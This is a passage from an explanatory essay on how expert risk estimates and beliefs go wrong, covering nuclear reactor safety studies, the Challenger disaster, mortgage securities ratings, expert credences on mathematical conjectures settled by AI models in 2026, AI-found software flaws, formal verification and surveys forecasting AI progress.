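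In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry power station in Alabama exposed a larger gap in the Reactor Safety Study, which came out a few months later. The fire burned through cables and disabled several safety systems that engineers had expected to fail independently. The study did not present fire as an important danger. This omission was partly due to missing information, since the builders of Browns Ferry had broken the rules for keeping cables apart and Rasmussen's team may not have known. But the rules existed because engineers already understood that one fire could destroy both a system and its backup.

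The team added an analysis of the fire to their final report, and made another mistake in it. The last four of the reactor's eleven relief valves had failed after five and a half hours because the tank of compressed air they shared ran out. The team treated this as a random event that took five and a half hours on average, and calculated a 63 per cent chance that it would have happened sooner. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just travelled 250 miles on a full tank would have a 15 per cent chance of travelling 500 on the next one.

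Some of the errors made reactors look too dangerous. For example, the study gave operators little credit for improvising, although improvisation saved the reactor at Browns Ferry. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which supported the electricity industry's position, put the most likely risk at a twelfth of the study's figure. But it also found the stated margin of error too small by a factor of 13. The study's critics and defenders therefore agreed that it greatly understated its uncertainty, even though they disagreed about whether it overestimated or underestimated the risk.

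Early in 1979 the NRC told its staff to be cautious with such calculations. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history by the NRC, points out that Rasmussen's team had named small cooling-water leaks and operator mistakes as significant dangers. The accident combined the two. In 1978 Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this finding. Rasmussen's team had done the relevant reasoning, but the NRC had made too little use of it.

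*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five cases of core damage worldwide in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, depending on whether the three reactors that melted at Fukushima in 2011 make one case or three. That is one case every 2,000 to 5,000 reactor-years. Rasmussen's central figure implies fewer than one case over that period, but the top of his range, 1 in 4,000, fits that rate quite well. The comparison is rough, since his team examined only two American reactors in detail and the one that exploded at Chernobyl had a very different design. But Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, report that other comparisons of this kind have almost always found the calculated risk much too low.

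### A launch every day for 300 years

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of *Challenger* in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), he pointed out that, by the managers' estimate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

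The evidence against that figure was easy to find. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman allowed that better parts and closer inspection might bring the risk below 1 in 100, but doubted that the technology of the time could achieve 1 in 1,000. He also criticized NASA's reasoning about the rubber rings that sealed the booster rockets' joints. On one flight, hot gas had eroded a ring a third of the way through, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. But the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, so the damage was evidence that nobody understood the joint.

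An O-ring in a booster joint failed on *Challenger*, which launched on an unusually cold morning. The night before, engineers at the booster manufacturer had warned that cold might stiffen the rings. The discussion of past flights concentrated on those with damaged rings, which showed no clear link with temperature. The commission later added the flights without damage. Rings had been damaged on all four of the coldest flights but on only three of the twenty warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage is less than 1 in 250. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used only pre-launch data to estimate that the risk of a catastrophic joint failure at the forecast temperature was at least 13 per cent.

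NASA lost *Columbia* in 2003 and retired the Shuttle in 2011 after 135 flights. If the risk of losing a shuttle had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 100, it would have been 39 per cent. The 24 safe flights before *Challenger* were too few to distinguish between the two figures, because even at a risk of 1 in 100, 24 flights in a row would succeed 79 per cent of the time.

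NASA recalculated the early risks using what it had learned over three decades. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk barely changed over the first 25 flights and then fell in steps, mainly after engineers learned from the two accidents what to fix. By the end it was almost ten times lower than at the start. The recalculation puts the early risk at roughly 1 in 10 per flight, so even the engineers had been too optimistic. But at that risk, the chance of the first 24 flights all succeeding was only 8 per cent, so either NASA was lucky or the new figure is too high.

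The Shuttle's programme manager, John Shannon, told a newspaper that "there was no way to know at the time", in remarks that collectSPACE reproduced. That reasonably excuses the failure to estimate the risk at 1 in 10, but it does little to justify the estimate of 1 in 100,000, which conflicted with the record of earlier rockets and with what NASA's engineers believed.

### Safe bonds from risky mortgages

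Before 2008, banks turned risky loans into securities that credit-rating agencies judged almost perfectly safe. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain the method with two bonds, each of which pays $1 but has a 10 per cent chance of defaulting and paying nothing. A bank pools the bonds and sells two $1 claims on the pool. The junior claim pays nothing if either bond defaults, and the senior claim pays nothing only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim has a 1 per cent chance of paying nothing. If the bonds always default together, that chance is 10 per cent, so the senior claim is as risky as either bond. Similarly, a second pump adds no safety if whatever disables the first always disables the second.

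Banks often pooled claims from many pools and divided them again. Tabarrok (2010), in *The Dark Magic of Structured Finance*, illustrates how this affects a small error. In his example, a claim on 100 mortgages that default independently fails if ten or more of them default. A new claim on a pool of 100 such claims, each on a different set of mortgages, fails if ten or more of those claims fail.

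| Chance that each mortgage defaults | Chance that a first-layer claim fails | Chance that the second-layer claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8% | 0.05% |
| 6% | 7.8% | 24.7% |

An error of one percentage point about the mortgages makes the second-layer claim about 500 times as likely to fail.

An analyst whose estimate of the mortgage risk is unbiased can still underestimate the risk of a second-layer claim if she ignores her uncertainty. If she thinks mortgage risks of 4 per cent and 6 per cent are equally likely and calculates with the average, she reports a risk of 0.05 per cent for the claim. But the claim almost never fails at 4 per cent and fails about a quarter of the time at 6 per cent, so its real risk given what she believes is about 12 per cent. Coval and colleagues recommend that agencies calculate with the whole range of plausible values, and note that far fewer securities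 would then earn the top rating, AAA.

Mortgages do not default independently, so Coval and colleagues also simulated pools in which defaults were correlated. When they raised the default rate on the underlying loans from 5 to 7.5 per cent, the senior claim on a single pool kept its AAA rating, but a second-layer claim that had also been AAA fell to BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating. At a default rate of 10 per cent, the second-layer claim lost half its expected value. When they kept the default rate at 5 per cent and raised the correlation from 20 to 60 per cent, the second-layer claim lost a quarter of its expected value.

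The rating agency Standard & Poor's estimated that a AAA security built from pools of mortgage debt had a 0.12 per cent chance of defaulting within five years. The American statistician Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that about 28 per cent of these securities defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted rate. Merrill Lynch brought 30 such AAA securities to market in 2007, and by the middle of 2008 the rating agencies had downgraded 27 of them to "junk".

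Some of the risk was hard to foresee because large-scale lending to borrowers with poor credit was new, so analysts had few past defaults to study. Nobody could be sure that house prices would fall across the country, but anyone could have asked what would happen if they did. In March 2007 an investment firm asked Fitch, another agency, in a telephone call that Coval and colleagues reprint. Fitch's staff said that their model assumed steadily rising prices, that it would break down completely if prices fell by 1 or 2 per cent for a long period, and that the damage might reach the AAA claims. They could work out this consequence when asked, but they had issued the ratings without taking it into account. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery later used information available before the crisis to build a simple model, which identified deals that went on to do worse than their ratings implied.

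Investors who wanted to check for themselves faced a heavier task than the agencies. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England calculated in 2009 that a buyer of a second-layer security would have had to read more than a billion pages of documents to understand it fully. Relying on the rating was a sensible use of limited time, as long as the agency had done the analysis.

The agencies also had reasons not to examine the securities closely. The banks that sold the securities paid for the ratings, and in 2006 this business brought in 44 per cent of the revenue of Moody's, the third large agency. Griffin and Tang, in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 deals and found that the AAA portions were on average 12 per cent larger than the agency's own model allowed. The model's figures predicted later performance better than the published ratings did. A shortage of computation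 cannot explain cases where analysts had a better answer and published a worse one. Sellers may also have exploited the buyers' limits, as in the theorem about derivatives. *Lemons and CDOs* (2012) reports that securities which banks put into these pools were later downgraded at least twice as severely as comparable securities outside them.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Each of these published figures was a probability on the assumption that the argument behind it was sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it was not:

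total risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, one chance in 1,000 of the catastrophe. The total risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a physicist who mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when speaking about the safety of particle colliders. Even if the report gave a figure that low, the total would still be about one in a million under the same two guesses about flaws.

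Allowing for the chance that a risk estimate is wrong matters much less when the estimated risk is already substantial. An engineer who put the Shuttle's chance of failure at 1 in 100 could mostly ignore this correction. But a manager who put it at 1 in 100,000, and gave the engineers a one in ten chance of being right, should have told the astronauts that the risk was about 1 in 1,000.

Ord and colleagues collected evidence on how often experts make mistakes. Journals retract only about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but according to one statistical model, the rate would be between 1 and 10 per 1,000 if every journal attracted as much scrutiny as the best ones. About 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were wrong, mostly because of slips in rounding or copying. Hospital staff get 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses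 wrong. Audits have found errors in around 88 per cent of the working spreadsheets examined. Ord and colleagues suggest that a reasonable guess for risk assessors is one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations. At that rate, a report with a hundred such calculations has nearly a 10 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake.

Besides correct calculations, an argument needs an adequate theory and an adequate model. In a prediction of an asteroid's path, for example, the theory is the physics of gravity, and the model involves a choice of which planets to include. The probability that the whole argument is sound is the probability that the theory is adequate, times the probability that the model is adequate given the theory, times the probability that the calculations are correct.

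The chance of a flaw and the risk if there is one are both guesses. Ord and colleagues agree that nobody can measure them accurately, but reply that even crude values can change how we see a tiny risk. The result depends heavily on those values. If each is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the total rises to 1 in 10,000. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000 and the risk given a flaw is one in a million, the report's one in a billion barely changes. Statistics on mistakes in journals and spreadsheets help estimate only the chance of a flaw. Most of those mistakes are harmless, so their frequency reveals little about how likely a disaster is when an argument fails. The formula is therefore better for showing that a figure of one in a billion is unjustified than for producing a better one.

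If an assessment puts a risk at 50 per cent, a flaw in it might just as well mean that the risk is lower than stated, but a risk of one in a billion has almost no room to fall.

A second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces the risk of relying on a flawed one. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But experts who trained together and rely on the same theory may well make the same mistake. The second argument then adds little protection, just as a third pump adds little if all three depend on the same cable.

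### Are some accidents normal?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on Three Mile Island, the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, and he doubted that better checking could make such systems safe. In a complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows so quickly and rigidly from the last that nobody has time to intervene. A university is complex, but a problem in one department seldom spreads to the next, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow classed nuclear power stations as extreme in both complexity and coupling.

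At Three Mile Island a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, when it meant only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. They also took the reading on another instrument to mean that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. None of these faults was serious alone. Perrow thought that extra safety devices might make matters worse by adding new ways for parts to interact. He also thought that operators of such systems face contradictory demands, because they need freedom to improvise when something unexpected happens but must obey central orders instantly when there is no time to think.

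Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organizations that seemed to combine central control with local discretion, including air traffic control centres and the crews of American aircraft carriers. A carrier's officers normally give orders down a strict chain of command. But when aircraft are landing, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a very junior sailor can stop a landing. These organizations train constantly, have people check one another's work, and reward those who report their own mistakes.

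The Berkeley studies are good evidence that Perrow's contradictory demands are not fatal, but weaker evidence of safety, because a good record may be luck. An organization with a 2 per cent chance of disaster each year has a 67 per cent chance of getting through twenty years without one. *The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the American political scientist Scott Sagan, examines one excellent record, that of the United States in handling its nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal for war, and pilots headed for their nuclear-armed fighters until an officer stopped them on the runway.

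Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained such near misses better than his critics' did. But Perrow's best-known example, the accident at Three Mile Island, may not support the theory. In 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at a similar reactor in Ohio, where the operators misread the same signs and also cut back the emergency water. An engineer at the company that built both reactors warned colleagues that it could happen again, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, argued in 2001 that ordinary good management could have prevented the accident. If he is right, the failure to pass on the warning contributed more to the accident than the system's complexity did. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, since he gave no measure of complexity or coupling and did not predict how often accidents would occur.

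### Failures chosen after the event

Inquiries examine the systems that failed. If a thousand engineers each correctly estimate that a different bridge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing each year, one bridge will fall per year on average. Investigators will then study the calculations for that bridge and find a simplification, though they would have found one in the other 999 sets as well. Lewis and colleagues compared this to someone playing the card game bridge who is dealt thirteen spades and gets into the newspapers, although every other hand was equally improbable. The counts of reactor-years and Shuttle flights are less affected by this problem because they include the successes. Even so, people remember these two technologies partly because of their disasters.

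Hindsight also makes an outcome look easier to deduce than it was. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff, who later ran the fault-tree experiments, gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People he told the outcome judged it more probable than others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. The link between cold and damaged rings is plain in a table of only temperatures and damage. But the rings were among hundreds of parts whose failure could have destroyed the Shuttle, and an engineer in 1985 had no way of knowing that ring damage and temperature were the data to compare.

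In these cases, errors of reasoning are hardest to separate from the effects of self-interest. NASA's managers and engineers had access to much the same facts, and their risk estimates differed by a factor of a thousand, but they also had different things to lose from a delay. The clearest reasoning errors are those nobody had a motive to make. For example, Rasmussen's team adjusted the probability of each size of radioactive release by adding a tenth of the probabilities of the next larger and next smaller sizes. Lewis and colleagues called this "plain wrong". The adjustment made reactors look more dangerous, and they remarked that there would have been an outcry if it had made them look safer.

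## Expert beliefs about mathematics and software

The axioms and definitions that settle a mathematical conjecture are available to everyone who studies it. A mathematician who believes a false conjecture has usually just not worked out what follows from things she knows, whereas Rasmussen's team may not have known about badly laid cables, and NASA's managers had an interest in protecting launches. A wrong guess about when somebody will prove a conjecture may come from missing facts, because the date depends on facts about the world, such as how many people are working on the problem and what tools they will have.

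Mathematicians rarely assign probabilities to their beliefs about open problems, and they used to wait decades to learn whether they were right. In 2026 they learned many of the answers at once. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 open problems on 6 October, and that AI models settled more in the following weeks.

### Ryan Williams's odds

In 2018 the complexity theorist Ryan Williams published a table estimating the likelihood of fourteen open claims. Seto's *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* reprints it. Williams gave 70 per cent to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT takes exponential time. He gave 25 per cent to the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that as clauses are allowed to contain more variables, the running time of even the best method approaches that of trying every assignment.

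OpenAI's algorithm of October 2026 refuted both hypotheses. It also refuted a claim that Williams had thought 15 per cent likely, that even checking a proof that no setting works can take almost as long as trying every setting. OpenAI's earlier release included a proof that random choices do not help programs with very little memory. Williams had thought it 5 per cent likely that they do.

If a credence of p in a claim is well calibrated, its expected squared error is p(1 − p). All four claims are false, so the actual squared error for each is p².

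| False claim | Williams's credence | Actual squared error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 0.70 | 0.4900 | 0.2100 |
| Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| Proofs that no setting works can be slow to check | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.1275 |
| Random choices help programs with little memory | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |
| Total | | 0.5775 | 0.5725 |

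Williams's errors were almost exactly as large as his credences implied. This is a good result, but it rests on only four claims, and a single algorithm decided three of them. In a passage quoted in a Stack Exchange answer, Williams warned that his numbers were "nothing too rigorous" and that their order mattered more. The order was coherent where it is easy to check. The claim about slow proofs (15 per cent) implies the strong hypothesis (25 per cent), which implies the ordinary one (70 per cent), which implies that P differs from NP (80 per cent).

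Williams had doubted the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis for years. In the slides for his talk *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, he called this a minority opinion and said there was no chance that anyone would prove him wrong in his lifetime. That was a safe prediction, because a proof of the hypothesis would also show that P differs from NP. He had tried several times to refute the hypothesis and failed, though the attempts led him to other theorems. Seto also believed the hypothesis was false, though he admitted that he had no real grounds for this. He won a grant to look for a refutation.

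Lance Fortnow thought Williams was too doubtful that P and NP differ. In *NP is Hard* (2018), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, he called a 20 per cent chance that P equals NP "nearly 20% too high". He argued that most theorems had turned out as experts expected, and that the field had seen no major surprise since the early 1990s. Later surprises were about how theorems were proved rather than whether they were true.

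The history may be right, but it is weak evidence. Fortnow wrote in October 2026 that, if OpenAI's proofs held up, one day had brought more progress than the previous three decades. If so, experts had gone a long time without a surprise partly because they had settled so few of the big questions. He had been more cautious in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), where he wrote that nobody could be completely confident of assumptions like the strong hypothesis, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. The strong hypothesis survived for another ten years.

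### Wrong by a tiny power

Gasarch wrote down his beliefs in about 2024 and published them unchanged, after the answers were known, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis and two others, one about the 3SUM problem and one about the all-pairs shortest paths problem. The 3SUM problem is to find three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero, which a clever method does in about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, which takes about n³ steps. These two hypotheses say that no method can lower either exponent at all.

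His main evidence was that many people had looked for faster methods without success. For P versus NP he had a further reason, since a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. He knew of nothing comparable for 3SUM or shortest paths, where only 15 to 20 problems are linked in this way.

All three hypotheses were false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents methods that take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP, based on a proof by an internal Anthropic model. Ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM method saves about 1 per cent of the work on a list of a million numbers, and would halve the work only on a list of more than 10³⁷⁶ numbers. For practical purposes, it was still correct to expect 3SUM to take about n² steps on any list a computer could hold.

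Other refuted conjectures failed by similarly small amounts. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only barely faster than n. Aaronson (2026) describes how an OpenAI model refuted this in May with an arrangement in which the number grows as n to the power 1 + ε, where ε is about 10⁻³⁸. These experts were wrong about whether any improvement was possible, but only slightly wrong about its size. Counting each conjecture only as right or wrong makes their understanding look worse than it was.

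Virginia Vassilevska Williams had come close to the 3SUM result. By her own account, she had been convinced since 2019 that some related conjectures were false, and had told many of her students how to refute them. Her plan needed a suitable algebraic identity. She tried one, and a student tried a few more, then left his notes untouched from March 2023 on. A 1982 paper contained an identity that works. After seeing the Anthropic proof, she gave the notes, the 1982 paper and the conjectures to a publicly available Claude model, which refuted the conjectures in 20 minutes.

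Without the student's notes, two Claude models each failed three times to find a refutation. One wrongly concluded from its failure that there was probably no refutation along that route. The notes contained no new mathematical facts, only the results of earlier thinking. Both the people and the models had stopped searching too soon.

### True, but sooner than expected

The Unique Games Conjecture concerns a large set of equations, each fixing the difference between two unknowns. Under the conjecture, finding values that satisfy just 1 per cent of the equations is NP-hard, even if some choice of values would satisfy 99 per cent. OpenAI's October release included a proof. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, lists the dates by which he had expected one. In 2006 he expected it by 2011, which was far too early. In 2016 he expected it by 2026, which was right.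 In January 2026 he expected it by 2046, which was also right, but he had been thinking of ten to twenty years and the proof came within the year.

The Riemann hypothesis, a claim about how the prime numbers are distributed, has a longer record. The mathematician Carl Ludwig Siegel recalled a lecture from around 1920 in which David Hilbert said he hoped to live to see it proved. Hilbert thought the youngest people in the room might see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, but that nobody there would see a proof that 2 to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The proofs came in the opposite order. The transcendence of 2 to the power √2 was proved in about 1930, Fermat's last theorem in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis, with the help of AI, in November 2026. Hilbert had died in 1943. Most mathematicians already believed the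 Riemann hypothesis, so the proof changed few minds about whether it was true.

Gasarch was also surprised by the proof of a conjecture about evenly spaced numbers, such as 5, 11 and 17. Erdős and Paul Turán conjectured that if the reciprocals of a set of positive whole numbers add up to infinity, the set contains evenly spaced sequences of every length. Two mathematicians proved this for sequences of three in 2020, and OpenAI's model later proved it for every length. In *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, Gasarch (2026) says he had thought people might manage four but that anything longer was out of reach.

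These late dates all came from underestimating the speed of AI progress, not from a mathematical mistake. In 2022 Fortnow thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that he failed to imagine models finding the proofs themselves within five years, and says he has given up predicting what they will prove next. His error about AI shows little about how well he reasons about complexity. Hilbert in 1920 and Gasarch in 2006 erred in the other direction, expecting proofs too soon.

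Fortnow maintains in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026) that P differs from NP and that neither a person nor a machine will prove it in his lifetime. One reader objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of research in months, so Fortnow would need to be equally confident that people could not find a proof in centuries. This is a good objection to his prediction about when a proof will come, but not to his belief that P differs from NP. Aaronson, in *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, avoided the difficulty by declining to choose between decades, centuries and millennia.

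Experts had never assigned a probability to some outcomes, so there was no credence to score. In October 2026 OpenAI found a way to multiply two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps. In Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), Gasarch guessed that this might be the best possible, partly because 2.25 is a "pretty number". He knew that the same guess had just failed for multiplying whole numbers, where an equally tidy formula could be improved very slightly. He expected either a faster method or a long period without news. A month later OpenAI proved that no method using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division can achieve an exponent below 2.25. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch says that he had never thought of such a proof, which makes this a case of unawareness.

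### Were the experts overconfident?

Gasarch gives himself one out of four, counting Unique Games as correct and the three failed hypotheses as wrong. Experts do better on a longer list. Their correct conjectures include Unique Games, the Erdős–Turán conjecture, and Erdős's conjecture about how few different distances a set of points can have in three or more dimensions, which OpenAI's model proved. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, reports a proof of a conjecture about quantum computing that he and Andris Ambainis made in 2009. However, Computational Complexity's *Would Erdos have been happy with the resolution* (2026) notes that people refuted Erdős's conjecture about sums and products without AI.

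These examples can't give a reliable success rate, because bloggers tend to write about results that surprised them or that they cared about. Formal records of expert beliefs are rare. Gasarch (2019) recalls that 152 theorists answered his earlier poll about P versus NP, but Lipton (2019), in *predicting when pnp is resolved*, found little data on other problems.

The problems AI solved are not a fair sample either. OpenAI's model solved under 10 per cent of those it received, so it must have failed on more than 3,300. A claim that a problem is hard is also easier to refute than to prove. As Fortnow pointed out in 2018, one algorithm is enough to show that a problem is easier than people thought, while a proof of hardness has to rule out infinitely many algorithms. P versus NP, for example, is still open. Suppose an expert believes a hundred claims that particular problems are hard, and ninety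 are true. If AI refutes five of the ten false claims but can prove only three of the true ones, she will be wrong about five of the eight settled claims, despite being right about 90 per cent of the hundred.

Logical induction would have guaranteed very little about any one of these conjectures, because a logical inductor can assign any probability to a single sentence on a single day. But its probabilities can't keep erring in a pattern that a fast program could exploit, so if hardness assumptions kept failing more often than their probabilities implied, a logical inductor would have to lower those probabilities.

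The failures of October 2026 are too few to establish such a pattern. They amount to two surprises, because the method behind the 3SUM result also refuted several related hypotheses, and the 3-SAT algorithm refuted every version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Similarly, a billion claims that depend on one digit of pi amount to a single test. Someone who was 90 per cent sure of each of two unrelated assumptions should expect both to fail one time in a hundred, and someone who was 70 per cent sure of each should expect it nine times in a hundred. People who treated the assumptions as nearly certain therefore look somewhat overconfident, but Williams does not.

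### Flaws in public code

A program's source code and the rules of its programming language largely determine what the program will do. Anyone can read the code of open-source software, so a flaw in it follows from public facts. The American programmer Eric Raymond wrote in the 1990s that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow".

Some software flaws have gone unnoticed for years in code that many people had read. In November 2024, Google reported that tests written with AI had found a flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet uses, and that the flaw was probably two decades old. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that a Claude model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

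Making code available to many programmers protects against flaws less than their number suggests. If a thousand programmers each had an independent 1 per cent chance of noticing a flaw, at least one would almost certainly find it. But most of them never read the relevant line, and those who do may assume that somebody else has checked it. Programmers who read the line and see nothing wrong have failed to work out what it implies, whereas those who never open the file lack a fact, even though it is public.

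The French technology site Clubic reported that people had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI. Krebs on Security, a news site, reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year. Because these figures count discoveries, they show that earlier totals were a poor guide to how many flaws existed, not that software became worse. Some of the newly found flaws may be in new code, though, and the totals don't separate these from older flaws.

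The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 per cent, which implies that the number they exploit roughly doubled too. A flaw that has been found still has to be fixed. According to Infosecurity Magazine, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list and another 4,866 that the company had reported to the software's maintainers.

### What a proof leaves out

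Testing checks a program on some inputs, while a proof can cover all of them. A small program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, which would take about 10²² years to test at a billion per second. A proof can be short for the same reason that a reader can solve the panel without trying all 1,024 settings.

Formal verification means writing a proof about a program in a language that a computer can check. It used to be too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, so most programmers were sensible to do without it. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after correcting bugs it found. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe, but verification only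 requires a proof for each particular program, and the programmer can rewrite code that is too hard to verify.

If the proof checker works, a verified program has the stated property on every input the proof covers, so nobody has to rely on Claude's reasoning or a human reviewer's care. Verification prevents mistakes about that property that come from overlooking a consequence of the code.

The stated property may still not be the one people wanted. Suppose a programmer wants a list-sorting program but specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The programmer also needed to say that the output must contain the same items as the input. Such an omission is easy to spot in a sorting program, but much harder in a bank's payment system, where the specification may run to many pages.

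Gasarch likewise worries less about bugs in Lean than about people translating a theorem into it incorrectly, so that the computer verifies a different theorem from the one they meant. A theorem in Lean can also differ harmlessly from the written version. Computational Complexity notes that OpenAI's Lean proof about 3-SAT establishes a slightly slower running time than the accompanying paper does, though either is fast enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

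Every proof about software depends on assumptions. One of Claude's proofs shows that certain test programs, built from a library for RISC-V chips, can't crash with a memory error. It applies only to programs that do one thing at a time, with inputs up to a set size. It does not cover other kinds of error, such as sending a payment to the wrong person. A proof about code also does not rule out a fault in the chip, just as an engineer's proof that an alarm must stay silent does not rule out a short circuit.

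## Forecasts and surveys of AI progress

Others besides Fortnow expected AI to take longer than it did. A forecaster can reason well and still get the date wrong, because the pace of AI depends on money, computer chips and discoveries that nobody can deduce in advance. But if rewording a question without changing its meaning changes the date forecasters give, missing facts cannot explain the difference, and we can detect the problem without waiting for the outcome.

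### Every task and every job

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey, run by the research group AI Impacts, of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. Of these, 1,714 were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 were asked the same about every occupation. Their combined answers give a 50 per cent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

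An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than people can presumably do every job better too. The forecast date for jobs should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in all three rounds of the survey it was more than sixty years later.

| Round | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
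| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The researchers may have interpreted the two questions differently. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but this explains a gap of decades only if they thought such a disruption quite likely. Grace and colleagues also suggest that some researchers may have considered physical work only when asked about jobs, or may have given the date when employers would adopt the machines. Both questions told them to ignore adoption, but some may not have followed that instruction.

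The order of the questions may matter more. Before estimating a date for all jobs, researchers gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. This is a form of unpacking that brings hard jobs to mind, and machines can do every job only when they can do the hardest one. Researchers who were asked about "every task" may have pictured typical tasks instead, just as Bar-Hillel's participants judged seven draws from a bag by a single draw. If so, the answer about jobs was better considered, though not necessarily right. The jobs researchers most often named as among the last to be automated were in computing and mathematics.

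Only 15 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted took part. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Such a bias could make both dates too early, but it would not explain the gap between them, because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random.

Another comparison in the same survey is less open to misreading. Half the researchers gave the years by which they thought a milestone would have a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of happening. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. A person with coherent beliefs would describe the same probability curve either way. For machines that can do every task, the first group's answers implied a 50 per cent chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34.

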